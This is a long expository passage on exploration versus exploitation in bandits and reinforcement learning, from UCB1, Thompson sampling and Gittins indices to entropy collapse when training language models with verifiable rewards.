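Here μ̂(a) is the action's average reward, n_a is the number of times the learner has tried it, and t is the number of rounds so far. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. It makes the score an upper confidence bound, a value that the true average very probably does not exceed. The learner judges each action by how good it could plausibly be, which researchers call optimism in the face of uncertainty. Taking a high-scoring action earns reward if the score comes from a high average, or provides information and shrinks the bonus if it comes from a lack of trials.

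The rule corrects the unlucky start that traps a greedy learner, where the better action gives a reward of 0 on its first trial and the worse one gives 1. After two rounds, their scores are 1.18 and 2.18, so the learner repeats the worse action. Each repeat lowers that action's bonus, while the better action's bonus rises because ln t grows and n_a stays at 1. Even if the worse action gives a reward of 1 every time, the better action has the higher score after six rounds (1.89 against 1.85), so the learner tries it again in round 7.

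In the long run, the better action has so many trials that its bonus is close to zero. The learner then takes the worse action only when that action's bonus makes up for the gap of 0.1, which means when n_a is below about 200 ln t. UCB1 therefore keeps exploring forever, at a rate that falls roughly as 1/t, and uses about four times as many trials of the worse action as the Lai-Robbins bound requires.

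The proof is simple enough to outline. For the learner to take a worse action a, at least one of three things must be true: the best action's observed average is below its true average by more than its bonus, the observed average of a is above its true average by more than its bonus, or the gap Δ_a is smaller than twice the bonus of a. For any given numbers of trials, each of the two misleading averages has a probability of at most t⁻⁴. Added up over all rounds and numbers of trials, they account for only a few mistakes in total. The gap can be smaller than twice the bonus only until a has had 8 ln T/Δ_a² trials. This gives

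$$\mathbb{E}[R(T)] \le \sum_{a:\Delta_a>0}\frac{8\ln T}{\Delta_a} + \left(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\right)\sum_{a}\Delta_a$$

The guarantee holds for any number of rounds T, but it is loose. With a gap of 0.1, it limits regret to about 1,100 over a million rounds and 553 over 1,000 rounds, although a learner that took the worse action in all 1,000 rounds would have a regret of only 100.

Auer and colleagues also simulated 100,000 rounds on seven problems with 2 or 10 actions. ε-greedy with a falling ε almost always did best when they tuned its constant separately for each problem, but it got worse quickly when the constant was off. A variant of UCB1 that also accounts for how much each action's rewards vary did about as well in most cases without such tuning, though they could not prove a regret bound for it. Later upper-confidence rules do reach the Lai-Robbins constant. *On Lai's Upper Confidence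 Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ren and Zhang, 2024) proves this for normally distributed rewards, with bounds that hold for any finite number of rounds.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson's 1933 method uses randomness instead of a bonus. The learner keeps a probability distribution over each action's average reward. In every round, it draws one value at random from each distribution and takes the action with the highest draw. The chance that it takes an action therefore equals the probability, under its current distributions, that the action is best.

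When rewards are 0 or 1, the learner usually starts by treating every average between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s successes and f failures, its distribution for an action's average is Beta(s + 1, f + 1). In the unlucky start, the better action has one failure and the worse one has one success. The better action then has a 1/6 chance of getting the higher draw, so the learner may well return to it soon. If the worse action's record settles near 0.5 before then, the chance rises to about 1/4 in every round.

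An action with a long poor record gets far fewer trials than one with a short poor record. If the learner is almost sure that one action has an average reward of 0.5, another action that has succeeded in 20 of 50 trials has about an 8% chance of a draw above 0.5. With 200 successes in 500 trials, the chance is only a few in a million.

Thompson sampling explores about as much as it needs to. After n trials of a worse action, the probability that it still looks best is roughly e^(−n·KL). The learner tries it with this probability in each round, so n grows quickly at first and then ever more slowly, reaching about ln T/KL after T rounds, which is the Lai-Robbins bound. *Thompson Sampling* (2012) used this kind of reasoning to prove the result for rewards of 0 or 1, in the first analysis of the method over a finite number of rounds to match the bound.

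### When the reward is many steps away

In a Markov decision process, the learner must explore situations as well as actions. A common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the learner updates

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)\right]$$

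where α is a step size that shrinks over time. If the learner stores a separate estimate for each state and action, and tries every action in every state infinitely often, the estimates converge to the true values. Singh and colleagues note that the learner can even choose every action at random. It would then learn the best policy without ever following it. To follow it as well, the learner must also let exploration fall to zero, for example by choosing at random with probability c/n(s), where n(s) is the number of visits to state s and c is below 1. The result assumes that the learner can get from every state to every other, which rules out traps.

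The condition does not limit how long learning takes. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a diver who starts in the top left corner of an N-by-N grid. At each step the diver sinks one row and presses one of two buttons to move left or right, but which button moves right varies from cell to cell. Each move right gives a reward of −0.01/N. A chest in the bottom right corner holds either a treasure with a reward of 1 or a bomb with a reward of −1, with equal probability. The diver reaches the chest only by moving right at every step.

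A diver who presses buttons at random finds the chest once in 2^N attempts on average, which is about a thousand attempts for N = 10, a million for N = 20 and 10¹⁵ for N = 50. A diver who always takes the action that looks best never goes there, because the chest is worth zero on average and the journey reduces their reward. A diver who values information but looks only one step ahead also gives up, because once they know which button means right in the first cell, pressing it again reduces their reward and teaches them nothing immediately.

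An optimistic diver assumes the chest holds treasure until they see otherwise. They move right wherever they know how, learn at least one new cell on each attempt, and know the best policy within N attempts. Thompson sampling can do almost as well if the diver draws a full set of beliefs before each attempt and keeps them until it ends. About half of these draws have treasure in the chest, so the diver can expect to learn the best policy within 2N attempts. Osband and colleagues call this deep exploration, because the diver accepts a series of losses to learn something at the end.

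The choice of exploration method matters much more in such problems than in bandits. Foster and Rakhlin point out that in bandits, the regret of ε-greedy grows as about T^(2/3), compared with √T for better methods. In a Markov decision process, its regret can grow exponentially with the number of steps per attempt. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) shows how Q-learning fails in a similar problem. All estimates start at zero, and every reward is zero until the learner makes a long run of correct choices. Until then, the updates change nothing and the learner keeps guessing. With A actions and H steps, it needs on the order of A^(H/2) attempts, or about a million for four actions and 20 steps.

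Simple exploration can be enough for some problems. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (2018) identifies structural properties of Markov decision processes that limit how much data Q-learning needs when it explores at random. Singh and colleagues list successes of learners with no deliberate exploration, including the best backgammon program of the 1990s and a system for controlling lifts. But Osband and colleagues suggest that crude exploration may explain why programs for Atari games and Go needed so much data.

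### R-max and UCRL2

*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) applies optimism to whole environments. The learner builds a model in which any action it has tried too few times in a state leads to an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward forever. It computes the best policy for this model and follows it. Once it has tried an action in a state a set number of times, it replaces the imaginary outcome with the observed one and plans again.

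The learner never decides explicitly whether to explore. If its plan leads to an unknown state-action pair, the learner learns about it, and if the plan stays among known pairs, that plan is close to optimal, because the model overestimates the value of unknown pairs. There are finitely many pairs, so exploration eventually ends. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's average reward comes within 2ε of the best after a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the numbers of states and actions, and the time the best policy needs to reach its long-run average.

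R-max does not keep trying every action forever, so it is not certain to find the best policy. Limited exploration is enough because the guarantee allows a small shortfall and a small chance of failure. The proof still requires at least (4NTR_max/ε)³ trials of each pair, where N is the number of states, T the time mentioned above and R_max the largest reward. For ten states, T = 10, rewards up to 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 64 billion trials per pair.

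*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) presents UCRL2, a method that uses optimism more sparingly. The learner records how often each action in each state led to each outcome, and puts a confidence range around every estimated reward and probability. Among all the environments within these ranges, it picks the one with the highest achievable average reward and follows the best policy for it. It recomputes the ranges and plans again when the number of times it has tried some action in some state has doubled since the last plan.

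With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret after T steps satisfies

$$R(T) \le 34\,D\,S\sqrt{A\,T\ln(T/\delta)}$$

where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and D is the diameter. The diameter is the average number of steps needed to get between the two states that are hardest to connect, using the quickest policy. It matters because one wrong action can take the learner to a poor region from which it needs up to D steps to return. If the environment contains a trap, D is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

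Regret is therefore sublinear, but the bound is uninformative until T is large. With 10 states, 2 actions, a diameter of 10 and δ = 0.05, it falls below the trivial limit of T only after about half a billion steps. Jaksch and colleagues also prove that for any method there are environments in which regret is at least 0.015√(DSAT), so no method's worst-case regret can grow much more slowly than √T. For problems that restart after a fixed number of steps, *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar and colleagues, 2017) presents an optimistic method that matches the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor once T is large enough.

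### When exploration changes the policy that is learned

The amount of exploration can also affect which policy a learner ranks as best. Q-learning updates its estimates using the best next action, whereas a method called SARSA uses the action the learner actually takes next, which may be random. SARSA therefore estimates how good an action is if the learner keeps exploring as it does now, while Q-learning estimates how good it is if the learner makes no random choices afterwards.

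Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) illustrates the difference with a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. The start and the goal are at opposite ends of the bottom row, and the cells between them are a cliff. Every step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the learner back to the start. The shortest path runs along the edge and takes 13 steps, while a detour along the top row takes 17. The learner moves at random in 10% of steps.

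Q-learning finds the path along the edge, which is the best policy for a learner that never moves at random. While it is still exploring, though, it has a 2.5% chance of randomly stepping off the cliff at each of the ten cells beside it, so more than a fifth of its trips end in a fall. SARSA includes these falls in its estimates and learns the longer path. It earns more reward than Q-learning during learning, but if exploration and learning then stop together, it stays on the longer path and earns 4 fewer points per trip. Zhong's *Comparison of Q-learning and SARSA Reinforcement Learning Models on Cliff Walking Problem* also found that SARSA stays away from the cliff and takes more steps.

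Singh and colleagues give an example with only three states. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no exploration, the better of two actions in one state is worth 75.8 and the other 74.9. If the learner explores half the time, these values fall to 58.6 and 58.8, reversing the order, because the action that was better leads to a state where a random choice lowers the expected return.

SARSA provably converges to the best policy if exploration falls to zero while every action still gets unlimited trials, so in the cliff problem it eventually learns the path along the edge. If the learner keeps exploring at a constant rate, it provably converges to the best policy among those that explore at that rate. That policy is right for a learner that will always make random moves, but too cautious for one that will stop exploring.

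### Low regret and the final recommendation

Regret counts every trial, but a cosmetics company that tests several creams before it sells any cares only about how good the chosen cream is. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) studies this case, in which a learner tries actions for n rounds and then recommends one. The learner's simple regret r_n is the difference between the average reward of the best action and that of the recommended one.

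If the learner recommends each action with a probability equal to its share of the trials, its expected simple regret is R(n)/n, so sublinear regret brings it to zero. But very low regret also limits how quickly the recommendation can improve. Suppose a learner's regret grows no faster than some function g(n), up to a constant, on every problem with rewards of 0 or 1. Then for any three or more actions with different averages, none of them equal to 1, there is an order of the actions for which

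$$\mathbb{E}[r_n] \ge \frac{\Delta}{2}\,e^{-C\,g(n)}$$

where Δ is the gap between the best two actions and C is a constant that depends on the averages. The smaller g(n) is, the larger the simple regret must be.

A learner with low regret spends few trials on actions that look bad, and the best action may be one of them. If the best action gives a reward with probability 0.6, the probability that it gives none in m trials is 0.4^m. Over n rounds, a learner with logarithmic regret stops trying an action that has given no reward after roughly m = c ln n trials, for some constant c. The probability that it abandons the best action this way is about n^(−0.92c), which falls only as a power of n. A learner that divides its trials equally among three actions tries each one n/3 times, so the probability that the best action gives no reward is 0.4^(n/3), which falls exponentially.

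The disadvantage appears only when n is large. Bubeck and colleagues simulated 20 actions and found that for moderate n, a learner that used an upper-confidence rule during the trials made better recommendations than one that tried all actions equally often. Equal trials give each action only n/20 results, while the upper-confidence rule soon concentrates on the best few. They never saw equal trials do better, because by the time n is large enough for that, both errors are usually too small to measure in a simulation.

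A method judged only on its final recommendation can also concentrate its trials. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes Successive Rejects, which divides n rounds into K − 1 phases for K actions and drops the action with the lowest average reward after each phase. Its simple regret falls roughly as exp(−cn/(H ln K)), where c is a constant and H is the sum of 1/Δ_a² over the suboptimal actions, each worse than the best by Δ_a. An action that is 0.1 worse than the best adds 100 to H, and one that is 0.01 worse adds 10,000, so nearly all the difficulty comes from actions almost as good as the best.

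## Can it be rational to stop exploring before the best action is known?

A learner that discounts later rewards can be right never to find out which action is best, even if no action is dangerous, as the first section's example of an untried action showed. If the possible gain is small, this is true even of quite patient learners. The regret bounds above, by contrast, favour learners that find the best action, however long that takes.

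Suppose one action gives a reward of 0.5 in every round. Another, which the learner has never tried, gives 0.6 in every round with probability 0.1 and otherwise gives nothing, and one try reveals which. The try earns 0.06 on average instead of 0.5, so it costs 0.44. With probability 0.1 it also raises the learner's reward by 0.1 in every later round, which is worth 0.01 × γ/(1 − γ) on average. Trying therefore pays only if

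$$0.01\cdot\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} > 0.44, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \gamma > \frac{44}{45}\approx 0.978$$

If the game ends after each round with probability 1 − γ, it must last more than 45 rounds on average for the untried action to be worth trying. With γ = 0.95, the expected later gain from trying it is only 0.19, so the learner is right never to try it. If the untried action is the better one, the learner loses 0.1 in every round.

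Its expected regret grows linearly, by 0.01 per round, and reaches 10 over 1,000 rounds, while a single try would have added at most 0.5. A greedy learner makes the same choice, but without calculating what it could learn from a try.

### The Gittins index

If rewards vary, trying an action once is no longer enough to learn how good it is. With several uncertain actions, the learner would have to plan for every combination of their results. But in the 1970s John Gittins showed that a learner can assess each action separately instead.

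The Gittins index of an action is the sure reward per round that would make the learner indifferent between two options: taking the sure reward forever, or trying the action with the freedom to switch to the sure reward later. Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, explains why such a switch is permanent. The sure reward teaches the learner nothing, so if switching was right once, it is still right in the next round. He calls this retirement. As a formula,

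$$G = \sup_{\tau\ge 1}\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t r_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t\right]}$$

where r_t is the reward from the action's trial number t, counting from zero, and τ is the moment at which the learner stops, chosen by any rule that uses only the results so far. The index is the highest average reward per discounted round that the learner can get from the action by stopping at the right time.

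In the example, the best rule is to try the untried action once and continue only if it gives a reward. This gives an index of 0.06/(1 − 0.9γ). The index equals the action's average reward, 0.06, at γ = 0. It rises to 0.32 at γ = 0.9 and 0.5 at the threshold of 0.978, and approaches 0.6 as γ approaches 1.

Scully and Terenin (2025) prove in *The Gittins Index* that if the actions are independent, a policy maximises expected discounted reward if and only if it always takes an action with the highest Gittins index. Weber's proof in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem* uses a gambler who pays a fee for each round of playing an action. The fee starts at the action's index, which is the highest fee at which the gambler can play without expecting a loss. Whenever bad results push the index below the fee, the fee drops to the new index, and it never rises.

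At these fees, no policy makes a profit on average, so the gambler's expected reward cannot exceed the expected fees. A gambler who always plays the action with the highest fee breaks even, because they never abandon an action in the middle of a good run. They also pay the largest possible total in fees, because each action's fees can only fall and discounting shrinks later payments, so paying the highest fees first gives the largest total. Their expected reward equals this total, so no other policy can earn more.

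The argument fails if trying one action reveals something about another, because the fees for one action then depend on what the gambler has done with the others. It also fails if an action changes while the gambler isn't choosing it. Scully and Terenin show that the index often still leads to good, though not optimal, choices in such problems.

Suppose that rewards are 0 or 1 and the learner initially considers every success rate equally likely. With γ = 0.9, Weber gives an index of 0.703 for an untried action, so the learner would turn down a certain reward of 0.7 to try an action with an expected reward of 0.5. The index falls to 0.5001 after one failure and 0.380 after two.

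If the alternative is a sure 0.5, the learner narrowly prefers to try again after one failure, but retires after two. It retires whenever failures outnumber successes by two. If the action's true success rate is 0.6, this happens at some point with probability (0.4/0.6)² ≈ 44%. The learner then permanently abandons the better action, even with a correct model and perfect planning.

*Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules In Clinical Trials* (Katehakis and Derman, 1985) also computes indices for less patient learners. The following results are for a choice against a guaranteed reward of 0.5.

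| Discount factor | Index before any trial | Index after one failure | Chance of abandoning an action with success rate 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 67% |
| 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 44% |

The two less patient learners retire as soon as failures outnumber successes by one. The learner with γ = 0.9 rarely gives up on an action that is much better. If the action's true success rate is 0.9, the learner has about a 1% chance of abandoning it.

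### Incomplete learning in economics

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who does not know how likely customers are to buy at each price. The seller repeatedly chooses from a finite set of prices, which are the actions in a bandit problem, and maximizes discounted profit over an infinite horizon. Rothschild showed that a seller who follows the optimal policy may never learn the true demand and may settle on a suboptimal price. Two identical shops can therefore end up charging different prices even though both follow the optimal policy.

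Banks and Sundaram (1992), in *Denumerable-Armed Bandits*, proved a more general result for a learner that discounts future rewards by a constant factor. The learner chooses among a finite or countably infinite number of independent actions, each belonging to one of finitely many types. At every point, the action an optimal learner picks has a positive probability of remaining the optimal choice forever, so the learner may never find out that another action is better.

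An action that survives in this way need not be good. Banks and Sundaram show that better types are more likely to survive if higher rewards are always stronger evidence of a better type, but not necessarily otherwise. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, found incomplete learning in a general model of independent actions, where the Gittins index gives the optimal strategy and discounting stops the learner from finding out more.

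Andrew McLennan showed in 1984 that a seller can rationally stop experimenting before learning the best price, even if any price change, however small, is possible. In his model, the seller can charge any price in a range and knows that one of two straight demand curves is the true one. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) gives an example of such a pair. At price p, a customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p under the first curve and 0.8 − 0.3p under the second.

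The best price is 0.78 if the first curve is true and 1.33 if the second is. At a price of 1, customers buy with probability 0.5 under both curves, so the seller cannot learn from sales at that price which curve is true. If the seller gives the second curve a probability of two thirds, a price of 1 also maximizes expected immediate revenue. If the seller keeps charging 1, their beliefs will never change, and they will lose 6% or 8% of the best possible revenue forever, depending on the true curve.

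A price of 1.1 would reduce expected revenue by only 0.005 per customer, and the probability of a sale would be 0.41 under one curve and 0.47 under the other. A price of 1.05 would reduce revenue by a quarter as much per customer, but the seller would need about four times as many customers to tell the curves apart. Smaller steps therefore delay the knowledge without reducing the total loss. McLennan proved that for some pairs of curves, the price under the optimal policy converges to the uninformative one with positive probability. Harrison and colleagues stress that discounting is crucial to his result. When they drop discounting, two modified versions of the policy that maximises immediate revenue keep the total expected loss below a fixed limit, however many customers arrive.

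Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, studied a much wider class of problems, including bandits in which one action gives information about another. The learner again discounts over an infinite number of rounds. They proved that the learner's beliefs always converge, but not necessarily to the truth. Complete learning is optimal in some of these problems and incomplete learning in others.

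An optimal learner can settle permanently on a worse action when trying that action doesn't reveal that it is worse. Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis, in *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy*, study actions whose average rewards all depend on a single unknown number. Every trial of any action gives information about that number, so an optimal learner settles on the best action with probability one. If they add one action whose reward is already known, the learner can settle on it permanently even when another action is better.

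Banks and Sundaram (1992), in *A Class of Bandit Problems Yielding Myopic Optimal Strategies*, consider another special case, in which every action has one of the same two reward distributions, one better than the other. The learner should then always pick the action most likely to have the better distribution, whatever its discount factor. This greedy policy is safe because repeated trials reveal when an action is bad.

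### A Bayes-optimal agent that stops

The environment in these models doesn't change, so a learner that has seen enough of an action has no reason to return to it. If an action might become good later, a learner could have a reason to keep checking it. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example in which the optimal learner still stops checking. The paper's main theorem concerns agents whose persistent exploration ends in disaster, but this example involves no danger.

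An agent chooses between an action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and one that gives 0 until some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent believes with probability 1/2 that the second action's reward never changes to 1, and assigns probability 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to it changing at step i. This is 1/4 for step 0 and shrinks quickly after that. The agent's discount factor is 0.9.

Cohen and colleagues measure a policy by its average discounted reward per step, which is 0.5 if the agent never explores. Suppose it tries the second action at step 0 and returns to the first for good if the try fails. The average is then

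$$0.25\times 1 + 0.75\times 0.9\times 0.5 = 0.5875$$

so the agent should explore at the start. Now suppose it tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every switching time up to step 100, and the probability that the action never becomes good rises to 102/103. Even if the agent could collect 1 in every step in all the remaining cases, one more try would give at most

$$\frac{102}{103}\times 0.45 + \frac{1}{103}\times 1 \approx 0.455$$

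which is less than 0.5. The agent should never try again, although the action may become good at step 101.

The agent can give up much earlier than step 100. After a failed try at step m, the probability that the action ever becomes good is 1/(m + 3). By the same calculation, another try is not worthwhile when this probability is below 1/11, so the agent can stop after a failure at step 9.

This agent is a simplified version of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable model of its environment and maximises expected discounted reward. Cohen and colleagues note that AIXI may also stop exploring, depending on its starting beliefs and what it has observed.

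### Beliefs, patience and other people

Whether stopping is rational depends heavily on the learner's starting beliefs. In the first example, if the untried action has a 10% chance of being good, trying it is worthwhile when the game lasts more than 45 rounds on average. The threshold is five rounds for a 50% chance and 495 for a 1% chance. A learner that is too pessimistic can stop when trying the action would be better. If half of such actions are in fact good but a learner with γ = 0.95 believes that only a tenth are, it loses 0.75 in reward on average by not trying.

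A more patient learner is more willing to explore. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) proves that with normally distributed rewards, the Gittins index approaches a high quantile of the learner's beliefs about an action's average reward as the discount factor γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.99, the index is roughly the value that the learner thinks the average reward has a 1% chance of exceeding. A very patient learner therefore behaves much like one that uses upper confidence bounds. But Banks and Sundaram's result on independent actions holds for every discount factor below 1, so even a very patient learner can settle too early.

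Stopping may be optimal by only a small margin. In the first example with γ = 0.97, never trying is worth 16.67, and trying once lowers this by 0.12, or 0.7%. Easley and Kiefer (1989) proved in *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data* that, however small a loss the learner will accept, it can learn every parameter that data can reveal by following some policy within that loss of the optimum. Other policies within the same margin lead to very different outcomes. So a learner that cares even slightly about the truth for its own sake, or suspects that its beliefs are wrong, has a reason to keep exploring even when stopping is calculated to be optimal.

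A group can also have reasons to explore that its members lack, because rewards that end for one person may continue for others. Suppose that in each round there is an 8% chance that a doctor retires and a 2% chance that a new drug replaces both existing ones. The doctor's discount factor is 0.98 × 0.92, or about 0.90, so the doctor should not try the doubtful drug. If the results pass to a successor, only the 2% chance matters, so the discount factor is 0.98. That is just above the threshold, so trying the drug is worthwhile.

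Sharing results between people who work at the same time has a similar effect. With γ = 0.9, a try reduces one learner's reward by 0.44 and later gives that learner back 0.09 on average. Each other learner who starts after seeing the result gains 0.1. Four such learners are enough to make the try worthwhile for the group, but the person who makes it still loses 0.35 on average and would need at least that much compensation.

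A society should not always be more patient than its members. If the chance of a new drug were 10% per round instead of 2%, the information would lose its value just as quickly for everyone, and a single doctor's successors would also be right not to explore. Even when exploring is worthwhile for the group, whoever goes first bears the risk. In the medical example, the first patient has a 90% chance of getting a drug that does nothing.

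## Do large language models explore enough, in training and in use?

Large language models can face the exploration-exploitation dilemma both in training and in use, and exploring well in one doesn't guarantee exploring well in the other. Reinforcement learning updates a model's weights based on the results of its own attempts, so the model learns nothing from approaches it doesn't try. After training, the weights stay fixed, but a model that works as an agent, choosing actions in a task, must still learn from the results that appear in its prompt.

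### How rewarding success narrows a model's attempts

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program draws one at random according to these probabilities. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the rule that assigns probabilities to possible next tokens based on the text so far.

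In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's final answers, for example to maths problems, and gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO, a common method, has the model write a group of attempts at each problem, say 16. It then subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right, each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then raises the probabilities of the tokens in the right attempts and lowers those of the tokens in the wrong ones. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

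Suppose a model uses method A in 90% of its attempts at a kind of problem and method B in 10%. A group of 16 attempts then has an 81% chance of including B at least once. If training raises the share of A to 99%, that chance falls to 15%, and at 99.9% it falls to 1.6%. If B is the better method but did badly in its first few uses, it is much like the good action that a greedy learner drops after an unlucky start. Its probability never reaches zero, but the model comes to use it too rarely for new results to correct the mistake.

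Researchers track this narrowing with policy entropy, which measures how spread out the model's choices are. At one position in the text it is

$$H = -\sum_{v}\pi(v)\ln\pi(v)$$

where π(v) is the probability of token v. If one token is certain, H is 0. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69, and a split of 95% to 5% gives 0.20. The usual figure is an average over all the tokens the model writes. A rapid fall towards zero is called entropy collapse.

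Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, worked out that a training update lowers entropy when it rewards a likely token or penalises an unlikely one, and raises entropy when it rewards an unlikely token or penalises a likely one. A token is "likely" if its probability is above e^(−H), where H is the entropy. Most tokens a model writes are likely, so rewarding right answers mainly reinforces what the model was already doing. Entropy collapsed quickly when the researchers trained only on right attempts and stayed high when they trained only on wrong ones.

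The training method adds to the effect. To keep training stable, GRPO usually stops pushing a token's probability further once it has risen or fallen by 20% since the model wrote the attempts. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that the limit on rises lowers entropy and the limit on falls raises it. Unlikely tokens reach the upper limit most often, so it mostly blocks updates that would add variety.

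### What happened in actual runs

The standard remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds a small multiple of the entropy to the quantity that training maximises. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, first compared bonuses of 0.001 and 0.005. The larger one held off the collapse in entropy better and led to higher test accuracy. They later tried five strengths from 0.0001 to 0.01, starting from a partly trained model with 7 billion parameters. At 0.0005 and above, including the 0.005 that had worked better in the first comparison, entropy eventually shot up and the model broke down, sooner with larger bonuses. At 0.0001, entropy still fell towards zero. The effect also depended on the training data. With the bonus fixed at 0.001, entropy fell steadily on one set of maths problems and rose steadily on another.

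Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, looked at what a model writes after such an explosion. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from Alibaba's Qwen series, with a bonus of 0.005. Entropy exploded at step 40, though it did not with a bonus of 0.001. After the explosion, the model spread its probability almost evenly over the whole vocabulary and wrote mostly meaningless text. Because the vocabulary is so large, the easiest way to increase the bonus is to make nonsense tokens more likely, and each odd token also makes the next position more uncertain.

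He and colleagues settled on a bonus that grows while entropy is below a target of 0.2 and shrinks while entropy is above it. The bonus applies only below the target. With one update per batch of attempts, entropy declined gradually and test performance kept improving. With two or four, entropy dropped to very low values within a few steps and performance stalled. The bonus prevented this collapse in a run with four updates, but entropy remained unstable, and they advise against using the bonus in that setting. Varying the number of attempts per problem from 4 to 16 had little effect on how entropy changed.

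In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 maths problems, varying one setting at a time to study what drives entropy. Raising the upper limit on changes in probability from 20% to 28% prevented entropy from collapsing and even increased it. Extra updates per batch amplified whatever trend entropy was already following. The extra updates raised reward on the training problems, but improved average accuracy on the maths tests by less than one percentage point. Less varied training problems lowered entropy, yet a model trained on about 600 problems did about as well as one trained on all 17,000.

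*Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) describes training a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to research questions by searching the web and inspecting images, using tools up to 75 times per attempt. Partway through, entropy dropped sharply and scores stopped improving. The team went back to the model saved at step 20, raised the entropy bonus to 0.005, cut the learning rate by a quarter and trained again to step 25. Entropy eventually recovered, and the resumed run scored higher on validation questions than the original one. Since they changed the bonus and the learning rate together, in a single run, the gain can't be credited to exploration alone. Restarting is also slow, because after the first five steps, collecting the 512 attempts for each step took about 25 minutes on average.

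*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) reports a more sudden failure. It compares six training methods on Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. One method, Clip-Cov, limits the updates that reduce entropy most. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with it answered 60.8% of MATH500 test problems correctly at step 3,600 but 0.2% at step 4,000, and stayed near zero. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share containing a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Because nearly every attempt was wrong, most groups of attempts contained no differences to learn from, so the model stayed stuck, though low entropy was not visibly the cause.

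Practitioners also disagree about Clip-Cov. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about failed runs on small budgets, describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30. Later versions of the run exploded instead. Raising the upper limit alone did not fix the problem, but Clip-Cov finally did.

### Healthy convergence or a premature stop?

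Falling entropy can simply mean that a model has learned. A model that knows the answer has no reason to spread its probability over wrong ones. Yu and colleagues make this precise with the entropy of whole answers. If p₊ is the chance of a right answer and p₋ the chance of a wrong one, then

$$H(\text{answers}) = H(\text{right or wrong}) + p_+H(\text{right answers}) + p_-H(\text{wrong answers})$$

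Suppose a model is right half the time, with four equally likely right answers and 16 equally likely wrong ones. Its entropy is 0.69 + 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.77. If training removes all the wrong answers and keeps the four right ones, entropy falls to 1.39. If training instead removes three of the four right answers and leaves the wrong answers unchanged, entropy falls only to 2.08. The harmful change lowers entropy less than the healthy one, so total entropy alone can't be used to distinguish them.

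The runs confirm that entropy alone is a poor guide to accuracy. GTPO, one of the six methods, drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model scored 71.0% on MATH500, almost the same as GRPO. Jin and colleagues found that the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy during training ranged from −0.89 on a coding test to +0.63 on a test of following instructions, and was weak on most of the maths tests. But when they held entropy near its starting level, accuracy on a hard maths competition was higher than in a run whose entropy collapsed. They also found that collapse made models overconfident, giving high probability to wrong answers as well as right ones.

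A better sign of a premature stop is that the model can no longer find answers it used to find occasionally. Yu and colleagues measured this by how many MATH500 problems a model solves at least once in 64 attempts and by how much of its original variety of correct methods remains. These are their results for some of the 7-billion-parameter models.

| Model | Right with a single answer | Solved at least once in 64 attempts | Variety of correct methods kept |
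|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.0% | 94.8% | 100% |
| GRPO | 71.8% | 93.0% | 89.6% |
| EP-GRPO | 73.2% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| GTPO | 71.0% | 89.6% | 85.9% |

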